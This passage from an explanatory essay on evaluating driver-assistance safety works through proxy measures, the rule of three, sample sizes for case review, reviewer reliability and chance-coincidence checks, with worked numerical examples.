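More seriously, this check covers only the events that the measure flagged. Suppose a manufacturer flags 1,000 of 100,000 trips for late takeovers, and reviewers find near-collisions in 40 of them. They also review 1,000 random unflagged trips and find none. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 unflagged trips could still contain a near-collision, or 297 of the 99,000. The measure might therefore have flagged all the near-collisions or as few as 12% of them.

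The proxy would still be good for finding cases, because near-collisions are at least 13 times as common in the flagged trips, but it would be weak evidence that near-collisions had fallen. To support that claim, the manufacturer would have to read many more unflagged trips, then check whether the proxy and near-collisions rise and fall together over time. Autopilot's escalated warnings would have failed this test, since they became rarer while drivers looked away more.

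A measure that works for monitoring one system may not work for comparing several, as the crash reports from Tesla and Ford show. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the assumptions before comparing systems: what ability the measure represents, how much use it covers and under which conditions, how the events entered the log, and what the comparison group is.

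### Finding problems that nobody has defined

Both methods need either something to count or a description of what is normal, and neither explains why an event happened. In the Philadelphia crash, investigators suspected that a phone was involved only because somebody looked at the photograph.

The rule of three also shows how many trips people need to review. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects a share p of trips, they need a random sample of about 3/p trips, which is 300 for a problem in 1% of trips and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. If the problem occurs in 5% of trips with hard braking, a random sample of 60 of those trips is enough. It makes sense to review both kinds of sample, because a problem that never leads to hard braking will appear only in the sample drawn from all trips.

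Readers can also miss problems in the cases they review. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. Individual reviewers recognised an estimated 6% to 93% of the true events, with an average of 65%. They did much better as a group. When at least 14 of the 30 called a case an adverse event, the estimated probability that it was one exceeded 99%. But the researchers inferred which cases were true events from the pattern of agreement, so they would not have detected a mistake that most reviewers shared.

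If an average reviewer from that study were as accurate on the 1,089 flagged flights, they would confirm 58 of the 90 real cases and wrongly accept 170 of the 999 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the cases they accepted would be real, so a company should have several people judge each case independently.

Once readers notice a pattern, the company can define and count it. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists calculate the probability of seeing a given number of cases by chance, based on the usual rate and the number of patients exposed. They then repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for under-reporting. If a car maker expected 0.5 cases of some new kind of late takeover and found 3, the probability of finding at least that many by chance would be 1.4%.

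That figure is misleading if the same 3 cases suggested the pattern, because people who read thousands of records will find some coincidences. The car maker should write down the definition, apply it to trips that nobody has read yet, and see whether the excess is still there.
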